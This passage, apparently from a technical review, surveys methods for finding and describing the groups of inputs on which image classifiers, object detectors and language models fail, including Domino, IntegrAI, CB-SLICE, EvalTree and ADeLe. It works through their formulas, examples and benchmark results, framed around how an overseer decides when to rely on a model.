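Domino fits 25 clusters and keeps those in which the predictions differ most from the labels. To describe a cluster, it averages the embeddings of its members, subtracts the average for the most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best fits the remainder. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a cluster of snowy stop signs would probably be "stop sign". For one large photo collection, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. That list probably includes "snow", but it can't include "bicycle behind a person" because each candidate adds only one word.

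Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a trained model and a known group on which the model's accuracy was clearly lower. Domino identified 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the tests on photos, the description Domino ranked first named the group or gave a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on why the model was weak there, so an overseer who reads only that description will usually get the wrong one. At least one of its top ten descriptions was right in 49% to 57% of cases.

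When a model had learned a false association, for example that sky means bird, simply sorting the photos by label and prediction worked better than Domino's clustering. Such a model's false alarms mostly show sky without birds, so they already form the group the researchers wanted to find.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which replaces CLIP with the internal numbers of the model under study, taken from the layer just before its output. PlaneSpot compresses these to two numbers per image, adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third, and clusters the images on all three. It ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors, so a cluster with 20 errors among 50 images (0.4 × 20 = 8) comes before one with 8 errors among 10 images (0.8 × 8 = 6.4). It doesn't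 describe the clusters in words, so a person has to look for the common theme in each, as the participants did in the study by Johnson and colleagues.

The evidence on whether to use the model's own numbers is mixed. PlaneSpot, which uses them, found 88% of the weaknesses that researchers had planted in artificial images of colored shapes, while Domino, which uses CLIP, found 64%. Both did worse on photos from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes, even though the researchers had relaxed the standard for a match. PlaneSpot found 48% there and Domino 38%. But when Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Domino's clustering on the model's own numbers, it did nearly 15 percentage points worse than with CLIP.

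The way the researchers created the weaknesses may explain much of this. Plumb and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a group in the training data, so the model had to learn to recognize the group to get it wrong, and its internal numbers then set the group apart. But a model may fail on a rare kind of image because it has not learned to distinguish that kind from others, and then its internal numbers help little in finding those images. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether planted weaknesses resemble natural ones.

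In their tests, all the methods did worse when a model had two or three weaknesses instead of one, often because they merged separate weaknesses into one group. Real models may have many. The tests also showed that the returned images can exaggerate a weakness. If a model recognizes 90% of the zebras that appear with people, a method that returns only the other 10% makes it look as if the model fails on all of them. To measure the error rate on zebras with people, somebody also has to find the images the model got right.

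### IntegrAI's search for regions

Domino and PlaneSpot analyze only the model's errors. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee, et al., 2023) also considers the person who sees the model's answer and can use or ignore it. Its algorithm, IntegrAI, looks for regions of the data where people should change how they use the model. For each case, it needs the correct answer, the model's answer, the answer a person would give alone, and whether people currently rely on the model there. For the driving photos in their user study, the researchers collected the human data on 400 examples and trained other models to estimate it for the rest.

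A region has a center c, a radius and a scaling w. A case with numbers x, which consist of its embedding and the model's answer, belongs to the region if

√( Σ (w × (x − c))² ) < radius

where the sum runs over all the numbers in the list. The scaling lets a region be strict about some numbers and lenient about others. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for darkness and one for traffic (real embeddings are not this tidy). A region of quiet night scenes might have its center at (0.8, 0.2), a scaling of (1, 3) and a radius of 0.5. A photo at (0.5, 0.3) has a scaled distance of 0.42 and falls inside. A photo at (0.8, 0.5) is exactly as dark as the center, but its extra traffic counts three times, so its distance is 0.9 and it falls outside.

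IntegrAI chooses regions by their gain, the number of mistakes people would avoid by following the advice for the region. Suppose that in a region of 100 cases, the model gets 10 wrong and people working alone get 30 wrong. If people without advice use the model's answer in a random half of these cases, they make about 20 mistakes. Following the advice "use the model" would reduce this to 10, a gain of 10. If they already used the model every time, the gain would be zero and IntegrAI would skip the region.

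So an IntegrAI region may contain cases that the model handles unusually well rather than failures, and the algorithm may leave out a serious weakness that people already work around. An overseer who is more interested in the model's weaknesses could run the search as if people always used the model. The search would then return regions where people working alone make fewer mistakes than the model.

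Searching for regions is difficult because a case is either inside a region or outside it, so a tiny change in the radius usually changes nothing and doesn't show which direction is better. IntegrAI therefore uses a soft boundary during the search, counting cases near the edge as partly inside. It penalizes regions that are too small, too large, or too mixed in their cases' best decisions. It then adds regions one at a time, as long as each brings enough gain, and takes a majority vote where regions overlap.

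Mozannar and colleagues first measured, mostly with simulated people, how many mistakes a team would make by following the advice for ten regions. IntegrAI's regions clearly beat every alternative only on driving photos, where the error rate was 17.8%, compared with 18.9% for Domino's. On exam questions, the error rate was 45.3% with IntegrAI and 48.1% with Domino, but k-means, a standard clustering method, also reached 45.3%. IntegrAI and Domino were almost level on COCO photos (22.6% and 22.7%), and IntegrAI was slightly worse on sentence sentiment (20.2% and 20.0%).

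### How well the regions match real properties

A region that reduces mistakes may not match anything a person would recognize. To test this, Mozannar and colleagues simulated a model and a group of people with known strengths and weaknesses. Each had four special regions, such as photos taken at night or questions on one subject, and was 95% accurate in the good regions, 60% in the bad ones and 75% elsewhere. The researchers then used the adjusted Rand index to compare the regions each method found with the ones they had defined.

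| | Driving photos | Exam questions | COCO photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntegrAI | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Domino | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| K-means | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| DoubleGreedy (an earlier onboarding method) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

This index takes every possible pair of cases and checks whether two groupings agree about it, which means that both put the two cases together or both keep them apart. It then corrects for luck:

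adjusted index = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The adjusted Rand index measures how closely a method's groups match the true ones. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score 0 on average. Suppose ten cases form two true groups of five, and a method puts one case from each group in the other. The two groupings agree on whether a pair of cases belongs together for 29 of the 45 pairs, or 64%. Chance alone would give 51%, so the index is 0.28, although eight of the ten cases are in the right group.

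The scores in the table are poor, though the index is strict and makes them look worse than they are. With two large groups of equal size, an index of 0.17 would mean that 71% of cases were in the right group, 0.07 would mean 63%, and 0.02 would mean 57%, compared with 50% by chance. The actual tests had more groups, so these figures are only a rough guide. IntegrAI had the best score in all three columns on another measure, the Fowlkes–Mallows index, but that index does not correct for chance.

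The test may be part of the problem, because the planted regions could overlap and IntegrAI looks for regions with a gain rather than dividing up all the data. But no method scored above 0.05 on the driving photos. Questions on one subject probably lie close together in the embedding because they share a vocabulary, while photos taken at night are probably more spread out because they can show anything from an empty highway to a crowded shopping street.

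### IntegrAI's descriptions

IntegrAI's second algorithm puts each region into words. It needs a short text for every case, for example a caption, and works as follows:

1. Give a language model the texts of 15 random cases inside the region and 5 outside, and ask for a sentence that separates them.
2. Turn that sentence into an embedding.
3. Find the case outside the region that is most similar to the sentence, and the case inside that is least similar.
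4. Add these two counterexamples to the lists and ask for a new sentence. Repeat as often as needed.

Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with a region of night-time highways without cars. The first sentence describing the region mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the empty road, because the captions mention cars only when there are some. The search for counterexamples then found a city street at night with many cars, which resembled the sentence but was outside the region. The next version contrasted clear highways with busy city streets, and after one more round, the sentence described driving on a clear, uncongested highway at night in various kinds of weather.

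The test results are less convincing than that example. The researchers treated the photos of each of 73 kinds of object in COCO as a region, and scored how close the generated word came to the object's name, with 100 being a perfect match. The score was 65.1 when the language model saw only cases inside the region, 67.0 when it also saw cases outside, and 68.0 after ten rounds of counterexamples. Each figure has a standard error of about 3, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Seeing outside cases did help in individual instances, such as producing "apple" instead of "fruit". All three versions scored higher than the 44.1 of SEAL, an earlier method that also uses a language model to describe clusters.

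Longer descriptions are even harder to score. For the empty highways at night, standard measures of text similarity scored SEAL's "Highway Nighttime Weather Conditions" higher than IntegrAI's sentence, even though only the sentence said that the road was not congested.

The descriptions for the ten regions in the real driving data were mostly too broad to be useful. One covers city streets and highways with varying weather, traffic and signage, which fits nearly every photo taken from a car. The descriptions of exam questions were often much clearer, for example "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience", but there the algorithm was also given each question's subject. The driving regions may have no common theme, in which case even an accurate summary from the language model would be vague.

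### Concepts inside the model

A separate language model can write a plausible description of a group without identifying why the model under study fails on it. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by taking the words of the description from the model under study. The method works only on concept bottleneck models, which first estimate which human-named concepts from a list are present, such as "water background" or "medium size", and then predict the class from those estimates.

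CB-SLICE takes the cases that the model got wrong and looks for the concepts with the most influence on the answer. If p is the model's probability that a concept is present, then

influence = (1 − p) × D(concept set to absent) + p × D(concept set to present)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new prediction is from the original one. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that a photo shows a waterbird, and p is 0.9 for "water background". Setting the concept to absent lowers the 60% to 20% (D = 0.335), and setting it to present raises it to 70% (D = 0.022). The influence is 0.1 × 0.335 + 0.9 × 0.022, or about 0.05. The large change counts for only a tenth because the model considers it unlikely. This is a drawback, because a concept that the model misreads with great confidence can get a low score even if correcting it would fix the answer.

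CB-SLICE then clusters the cases the model got wrong by their values for the most influential concepts. It favors clusters whose members share both the true values and the model's estimates, so that each cluster contains one kind of concept error. It describes each cluster with a short list of the concepts that most affect membership, noting whether the model estimated each one correctly.

That note separates two kinds of failure. In one test, a model had to add two handwritten digits, and CB-SLICE found a group in which it read a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. Here the model gets the concept itself wrong, and the developers need more examples that show the difference between a 3 and a 2. In another group, the model read two 1s correctly but still got the sum wrong. The researchers had colored 90% of such pairs red in the training data, so the second stage had little training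 on pairs of 1s in plain color. Adding more of these plain pairs would help much more than adding more varied 1s.

The concepts can also show what an obvious explanation leaves out. In a dataset called Waterbirds, most landbirds appear on land, so a water background may lead a model to mistake a landbird for a waterbird. Background alone doesn't explain these errors, though, because Konforti and colleagues found that the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. In one group of errors, the model had also wrongly judged the bird to be medium-sized, and 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds.

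The researchers compared CB-SLICE with other methods on four datasets with known weak groups. Precision at 10 is the share of a slice's ten highest-ranked images that belong to the known group, and purity is the same share for the whole slice. The figures are for models that learned both stages together.

| | Precision at 10: CB-SLICE | Precision at 10: Domino | Purity: CB-SLICE | Purity: Domino |
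|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| MNIST-Sum (adding two digits) | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The comparison favors CB-SLICE because it sorts only the errors, while Domino sorts all the images. A known weak group makes up a larger share of the errors than of the whole dataset, so even a random selection of errors would score higher than a random selection of images. Konforti and colleagues think sorting only the errors probably explains CB-SLICE's advantage.

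CB-SLICE's main limitation is that it needs a list of concepts and a concept bottleneck model. Somebody has to supply the list and usually label the concepts in the training images (112 for the birds, plus the background), although a program generated the concepts for the cats and dogs. The method can't name a concept that isn't on the list, such as "snow", and rules over recorded features have the same problem. Most deployed models aren't concept bottleneck models. A developer could train one on the same data to look for weaknesses, but would then need to check that the deployed model shares them.

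### Hypotheses about objects and their relations

The methods described so far mostly deal with models that give one answer per image. An object detector gives many, and it may fail on a bicycle because of the person standing in front of it. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple look for such failures by reversing the usual order, writing the descriptions first and then testing whether the model fails on the cases that fit them.

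The descriptions, or hypotheses, come from two places. A language model receives the task and lists likely difficulties, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, also describes objects in a sample of the images, and the language model turns recurring features into further hypotheses. The vision-language model then looks at each object, with its position marked, and answers whether it fits the hypothesis. GH-ESD uses the model's internal scores for the two possible answers to calculate a match between 0 and 1:

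match = e^(score for yes) / (e^(score for yes) + e^(score for no))

If a hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as the match gets stronger. GH-ESD therefore sorts all the objects with a match above 0.5, moves a window along the list, and fits a straight line to the errors in each window. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, which means the error rate rises by more than 2 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in the match.

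This test can miss a serious problem. If a detector fails on 60% of the objects that fit a description, whether the match is 0.6 or 0.95, the line will be flat. Small windows can also produce steep lines by chance. If a window held five objects with matches of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector missed only the last one, the slope would be 20, a hundred times the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation, which checks whether errors and matches rise together and requires the result to be statistically significant. It did about as well (a combined precision and recall score of 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the slope) and remained stable after a correction for testing many hypotheses, so it seems the safer choice.

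To test GH-ESD, the researchers collected the errors of several models on about 12,000 images of everyday scenes, roads and faces. Three experts defined 21 kinds of failure for object detection and 21 for segmentation, the task of outlining objects exactly. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these kinds of failure. In the detection tests, GH-ESD reached a precision at 10 of 0.73, against 0.63 for HiBug2, the strongest competitor, which tags each object and searches for combinations of tags that go with errors. When HiBug2 used the same language model as GH-ESD, their precision at 5 was almost equal (0.78 for GH-ESD and 0.77 for HiBug2). The benchmark is also easier than real use, because the researchers replaced all errors outside the defined groups with correct answers.

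GH-ESD produced 102 hypotheses, while HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags. Of the hypotheses, 74% were related to one of the experts' failure groups, compared with 36% of the tag combinations. The hypotheses together covered 90% of the experts' groups, and the tag combinations covered 71%. Tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded" can't express what is blocking the view, or that a dumpster looks like a truck. But Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged this comparison, so it may have favored its own style.

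Most of the useful hypotheses came from the language model's general knowledge. Used alone, these hypotheses reached a precision at 10 of 0.62, while those from the images reached only 0.21. General knowledge is often enough, since it includes the difficulty detectors have with objects in the dark or behind other objects. It is less likely to include a problem specific to one company's camera.

Some evidence suggests that the descriptions are useful to developers. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector with extra weight on images that fit the description "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Its average precision (a standard score for detectors) on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, whereas retraining with equal weight on all bicycle photos raised it to only 28.6.

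Scores from different papers on slice discovery are hard to compare, even when the dataset and measure have the same names. On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues report a precision at 10 of 1.00 for Domino, while Konforti and colleagues measured between 0.42 and 0.72, depending on the model they examined. They also changed the validation images to share the bias of the training data, which leaves few examples of the weak groups to find.

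### Applying a description to a new case

The five methods also differ in whether they give an overseer a membership test that works without the correct answer.

| | Data needed besides inputs, correct answers and model outputs | Where the words come from | Do they reflect the model's own processing? | Can a new case be tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | An embedding shared by images and text, and a list of phrases | The closest phrase on the list | No | Not directly, because the clusters use the correct label |
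| PlaneSpot | The model's internal numbers | A person who looks at the images | The groups do, but a person adds the words | Not directly, because it clusters each true class separately |
| IntegrAI | Human answers and reliance, an embedding, and a text for each case | A language model that contrasts cases inside and outside | No | Yes, by distance from the center |
| CB-SLICE | A concept bottleneck model and its concepts | The model's own concepts | Yes | Yes, from the estimated concepts |
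| GH-ESD | A language model and a vision-language model | Hypotheses written before the test | No | Yes, if the object's position is known |

With IntegrAI, the computer and the overseer may use different tests to decide whether a photo belongs to a region. The computer measures distance in the embedding, while the overseer reads a description such as "city streets and highways with varying weather", which fits far more photos. The error rate measured for the region therefore doesn't apply to all the photos that fit the description.

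CB-SLICE can assign a new case to a cluster, but it builds the clusters from errors alone. Many correctly classified cases may fall into the same cluster, so somebody has to run all the validation cases through CB-SLICE to find the region error rate. Misread concepts are also harder to catch than rare combinations of correctly read concepts. A rare combination is visible in the model's list of concepts, but if the model reads a 3 as a 2, the list looks much like the one for a real 2.

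GH-ESD has the advantage of applying the same sentence that the overseer reads. It works well for false alarms, because the detector has marked where it detected an object. If the detector misses a bicycle, there is no marked position, so the vision-language model has to assess the whole photo. In a test with faces partly hidden by objects, assessing whole images lowered the precision at 10 from 0.80 to 0.60. Checking 20 descriptions against 10 objects also takes 200 questions per photo, which is feasible for a catalogue of road signs but probably too slow for a moving car.

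## Describing where a language model fails

A stop-sign detector does one job, so a description of its failures only has to name the kind of photo it gets wrong. A general-purpose language model may draft contracts, solve equations and repair programs, and nobody can list all its tasks in advance. These tasks also share no data columns or visual features for grouping failures. Researchers therefore usually describe a language model's failures by the skill a task requires, such as adding fractions, or by the task's difficulty.

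The descriptions also go out of date quickly, because developers replace their models within months. Stringham and colleagues sorted the same school maths problems by the skill each one tests, and looked for skills where at least a third of a model's answers were wrong. GPT-4o had one such skill, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five and Claude 3 Haiku had seven. A team that had spent two months listing one model's failures would have had to start again for the next. The amount of work needed to repeat the search therefore matters much more for these models than for a model that stays in service for years.

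### EvalTree's tree of skills

On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini gets 75.1% of the questions on combinations and arrangements right, but only 49.1% of those on geometric relationships that need trigonometry. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, developed a program that finds such gaps automatically. Its output is a weakness profile, a short list of skills on which the tested model does badly. EvalTree works as follows:

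1. GPT-4o mini reads each test question together with its correct solution and names the skill needed, without mentioning any details of the question.
2. Another model turns each of these phrases into an embedding.
3. K-means splits the questions into groups with similar embeddings. EvalTree tries every number of groups from 2 to 10 and keeps the split whose groups are the most compact and the furthest apart. It then splits each group in the same way until no split is good enough.
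4. The result is a tree with all the questions at the root and single questions at the leaves. GPT-4o mini works upwards from the leaves and sums up the skills under each branching point (node) in one phrase.
5. EvalTree calculates the tested model's accuracy at every node and reports the nodes where it is reliably low.

Only step 5 uses the tested model's answers, so when a new model comes out, a developer can keep the tree, run the new model on the same questions and get a new profile with little extra work.

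The user decides what counts as low by setting a threshold τ. Suppose a node contains n questions, of which the model gets k right. If its true accuracy were exactly τ, the chance of getting k or fewer right would be

p = sum over x from 0 to k of C(n, x) × τ^x × (1 − τ)^(n − x)

and the node passes the test for low accuracy if p is below 0.05. With τ at 40%, a node with 50 questions passes if the model gets 13 or fewer right (26%), while a node with 500 questions passes at about 36%. A node with five questions can't pass at all, since a model with a true accuracy of 40% would get all five wrong about 8% of the time.

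EvalTree is also designed to avoid reporting a skill that is too broad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 30 of 50 questions on the four basic operations right and 15 of 100 on abstract algebra, for a total of 45 out of 150 on algebra. Algebra as a whole passes the test for low accuracy, but "algebra" would be a poor description of the weakness because the model does reasonably well on the basic operations. EvalTree therefore reports a node only if every branch with at least 20 questions also passes the test. Here it skips algebra and reports abstract algebra, provided that the branches of that size under abstract algebra pass too. Smaller branches aren't checked, so a reported weakness can still include a small area that the model handles well.

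Raising τ adds skills on which the model is mediocre, and lowering it leaves only severe failures. But EvalTree tests many nodes without correcting for the number of tests, so some will be labelled weak by chance. Zeng and colleagues leave users to allow for this when choosing τ. Reassuringly, when they placed new questions in the tree, accuracy on those that fell in weak nodes was generally below τ.

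An overseer would have trouble repeating that check on live questions. To place a question in the tree, EvalTree needs the skill phrase, which GPT-4o mini writes using the correct solution. For benchmarks that give only final answers, Zeng and colleagues used a solution written by GPT-4o mini instead, which they acknowledge may contain errors. A deployed system could do the same, but the membership test would then be least reliable on questions that the helper model can't solve either.

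### How EvalTree compares with other profiling methods

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two methods that also use language models. TextDiff shows a language model 50 questions that the tested model got wrong and 50 that it got right, asks for 20 possible weaknesses, and keeps those on which the tested model has the lowest accuracy. QualEval derives a flat list of 20 skills from the whole benchmark, assigns two of them to each question, and reports the skills on which the tested model has the lowest accuracy.

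Nobody knows the full list of a real model's weaknesses, so the researchers invented a model with ten planted weaknesses. In one version, the model had a 70% chance of correctly answering a question that involved none of them, 14% if the question involved one, and about 3% if it involved two. Each method then reported ten weaknesses on MATH. In the table, precision is the share of questions fitting a reported weakness that also fit a planted one. Recall is the share of questions fitting a planted weakness that also fit a reported one. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

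| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

EvalTree has the best F1 but the lowest recall. QualEval covers almost every affected question because its descriptions are so broad. For instance, one planted weakness was the use of Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. EvalTree named these formulas, while QualEval reported a weakness in solving linear, polynomial and quadratic equations in general. A teacher who followed QualEval's list would stop using the model for a lot of algebra that it does well. But EvalTree's descriptions miss about a fifth of the affected questions, so QualEval's broader list may be better where a missed error would be very harmful.

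The results for a real model are less clear-cut. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, got 48.7% of the MATH test questions right. TextDiff reported matrices and determinants as a weakness, but the model's accuracy there was 60%, above its overall accuracy, so the description was false. EvalTree reported a weakness in polynomial equations with complex roots, where accuracy was only 16.7%, although that figure could come from as few as six questions. It also reported a weakness in working with different numeral systems, where accuracy was 46.5%, only slightly below the overall figure. Over the full range of profile sizes, the model's accuracy was lower on the weaknesses EvalTree reported than on those reported by the other two methods.

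EvalTree is also cheaper. Identifying 20 weaknesses on MATH cost about 20 times as much in language model use with TextDiff as with EvalTree, and about 8 times as much with QualEval.

A developer can act on a weakness profile by collecting training data for the listed skills. Zeng and colleagues generated 128 new problems aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had found and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 48.7% to 52.4%, 2.5 times the gain from training on 128 general mathematics problems. A small programming model improved from 29.2% to 36.9% on data-science problems.

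A model can score low because of how its answers were judged. EvalTree's profile of GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, included a node about "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication", on which much weaker models ranked above GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues read the requests in this node and found that many were toxic. An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of them, compared with 4.7% on the whole site. When only one of the two answers was toxic, voters chose it 87% of the time, so GPT-4 lost votes for refusing. The node's description didn't mention toxic requests, and an overseer who read only the profile might have concluded that GPT-4 was bad at tactful communication.

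### Descriptions by difficulty

A list of skills drawn from one benchmark may not help with a task outside that benchmark. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to solve this by rating every task on the same 18 scales. Their method, ADeLe, has scales for reasoning and similar abilities, for five areas of knowledge, and for how unusual and how long a task is. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. For example, a puzzle about what Sally believes after Anne secretly moves her marble might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

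GPT-4o rates each question using a written guide that describes every level and gives three examples of it. Five people also rated a sample of questions and agreed on a level for each. The correlation between these agreed levels and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86.

The length scale distinguishes tedious tasks from hard ones. A model that gets simple additions right 95% of the time will get all ten on a sheet right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10), assuming independent errors. A benchmark that scores each sheet as right or wrong would make the model look worse at arithmetic than it is.

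Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they take the questions that are no more demanding on any other scale, plot the model's success rate at each level, and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability is the level where the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. It answers 62% of the questions used for that curve correctly, but this average depends on the mix of questions. If the researchers repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, while the ability would stay at 4.3.

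A failure description can then take the form "demand above level k". For example, Llama 3.1 405B gets more than 60% of questions wrong when they need natural-science knowledge at level 5 or above. A language model can use the same guide to check whether a new question meets this condition, without seeing the tested model's answer. Unlike "complex problem solving", a level has a written definition. But a model's ability, the level at which it is right half the time, is usually a poor choice for k, because a model with an ability of 4.3 may still make many mistakes at level 3. An overseer who can tolerate only 10% errors needs to set k at the lower level where the curve shows 90% accuracy.

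The scales also measure strong models poorly, because the benchmarks contain few questions above level 5 and the best of the 15 models still got many of the level 5 questions right. An ability above 5 is therefore an extrapolation. It depends partly on an artificial point, a success rate of zero at level 20, which the researchers added to every curve and gave as much weight as all the real data together. Current models are considerably stronger than those in the study, so finding the level at which they start to fail would require harder questions.

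### Predicting failures on unfamiliar tasks

To test whether the ratings predict failures, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each language model. An assessor is a second model that estimates, before the language model answers a question, how likely the answer is to be right. Their assessor is a random forest that uses the 18 ratings and the chance of guessing the answer. They compared it with a small Llama model trained on the text of the questions, and with a random forest that uses word embeddings.

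The table shows the AUROC, the probability that an assessor gives a higher score to a random question the model gets right than to a random question the model gets wrong. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. The averages give more weight to the more accurate language models.

| What was new to the assessor | Demand ratings | Trained Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questions, but not the kind of task | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
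| The kind of task | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings are no better than the trained Llama model at predicting which questions a model will answer correctly. They are more useful on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the assessor based on word embeddings does no better than chance. On new benchmarks, the probabilities predicted from the ratings differ from the actual success rate by an average of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the trained Llama model.

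Unlike the averages, the results for individual language models differ widely. When the benchmark was new, the AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, the most accurate model in the study. Zhou and colleagues think that predictions get worse on new benchmarks mainly because their questions cover too few of the possible combinations of demands. They also point to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the strongest models. Because of that shortage, today's models would probably be even harder to predict with the same questions.

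These results come from the random forest, which can't be written as a readable sentence. A single rule such as "natural-science demand at level 5 or above" is readable but will usually predict less well. The researchers found that six of the scales came close to the full result, so a short list of rules may keep much of the accuracy, but that would need testing.

Microsoft Research's *ADeLe*, a 2026 post about the version of the study published in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B perform on unfamiliar tasks. The closest figures in the 2025 preprint are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models, but those are for familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that are right. On new benchmarks, the preprint's AUROCs are 0.83 and 0.82, which are safer figures for an overseer to plan with.

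*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) ties difficulty levels to the estimated share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly, which could make "level 4" easier to understand. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe's questions in work on propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

### How much to accept at a given error tolerance

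*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) measures the share of questions a model can answer while keeping its error rate within what the overseer can tolerate. From this share, called the predictably valid region, an overseer can see how many questions to leave to the model, which an AUROC doesn't show. To find it, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues sort the questions by the assessor's prediction and, starting with the safest, accept as many as possible while keeping the error rate among the accepted questions within the tolerance.

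Suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 questions right, and an assessor sorts them as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Questions, safest first | Errors among them | Share accepted so far | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 4 | 10% | 4.0% |
| Next 200 | 24 | 30% | 9.3% |
| Next 500 | 127 | 80% | 19.4% |
| Last 200 | 95 | 100% | 25.0% |

An overseer who tolerates a 20% error rate can leave about 80% of the questions to the model. That share falls to about 30% at a tolerance of 10%, and to about 10% at a tolerance of 5%. The assessor in this example has an AUROC of about 0.69, so even an assessor that is clearly better than guessing leaves most of the questions to people if the tolerance is strict.

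Pacchiardi and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors. They trained the assessors on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard exam questions, and tested them on other questions from it. Most of the assessors did little better than guessing, and the best had an AUROC of around 0.7. The best pairs could accept a good share of the questions at a tolerance of 20%, but the share dropped sharply at 10% and was close to zero for every pair below 5%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks that the assessors had not seen, the regions were even smaller.

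The ranking of the pairs also changed with the tolerance, and the pairs that did best on MMLU-Pro were not the best on BIG-Bench Hard. A developer who picks a model and an assessor at a tolerance of 20% may therefore have picked the wrong pair for a hospital that needs 5%.

PredictaBoard's assessors were basic, and none used the language model's inner workings, so better assessors may accept more questions. PredictaBoard's assessors also work from embeddings, so they select questions without describing them. ADeLe's ratings would be a natural replacement for the embeddings, since they predict better on unfamiliar benchmarks and have names that people can understand.

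### Recovering known failure groups

Most tests so far have measured whether a method can find low accuracy or predict errors. Stringham and colleagues instead tested whether a method can correctly describe a known failure. They used MathCAMPS, which has 4,900 school maths problems labelled with 49 educational standards such as "Solve linear equations in one variable". They also used the mathematics and health questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions labelled by subject. For each model, they kept the standards or subjects with an error ratio of at least 0.5, hid the labels, and checked whether four methods could recover them from the questions.

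- Direct prompting gives GPT-4o all the questions that the tested model got wrong and asks what they have in common.
- D5 shows GPT-4o both wrong and right cases and asks what distinguishes them. GPT-4o then checks which questions in a sample fit each proposed description.
- IntegrAI searches for regions in the embeddings and describes each of them, here with a setting that looks only for the model's errors.
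- The mapper graph method sorts the embeddings into small overlapping clusters and links those that share members. It merges linked clusters that contain errors as long as this increases the error ratio times the error coverage, and GPT-4o then describes the errors in each merged cluster.

Another language model, o3-mini, compared every generated description with every known one and scored the match from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect). For example, "requires addition of fractions" scored 3 against a standard on adding and subtracting fractions, because it leaves out subtraction. The final score takes the best match for each known group and averages these:

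score = (best match for group 1 + … + best match for group K) / K

If there are two known groups and the closest descriptions score 4 and 3, the method gets the average, 3.5. The researchers read some of the descriptions and judged that a 4 is generally detailed enough, a 3 often omits something important and can mislead, and a 2 is useless for teaching.

| Tested model and questions (known groups) | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
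|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS (1) | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MathCAMPS (5) | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS (7) | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS (4) | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS (7) | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU mathematics (5) | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU health (2) | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

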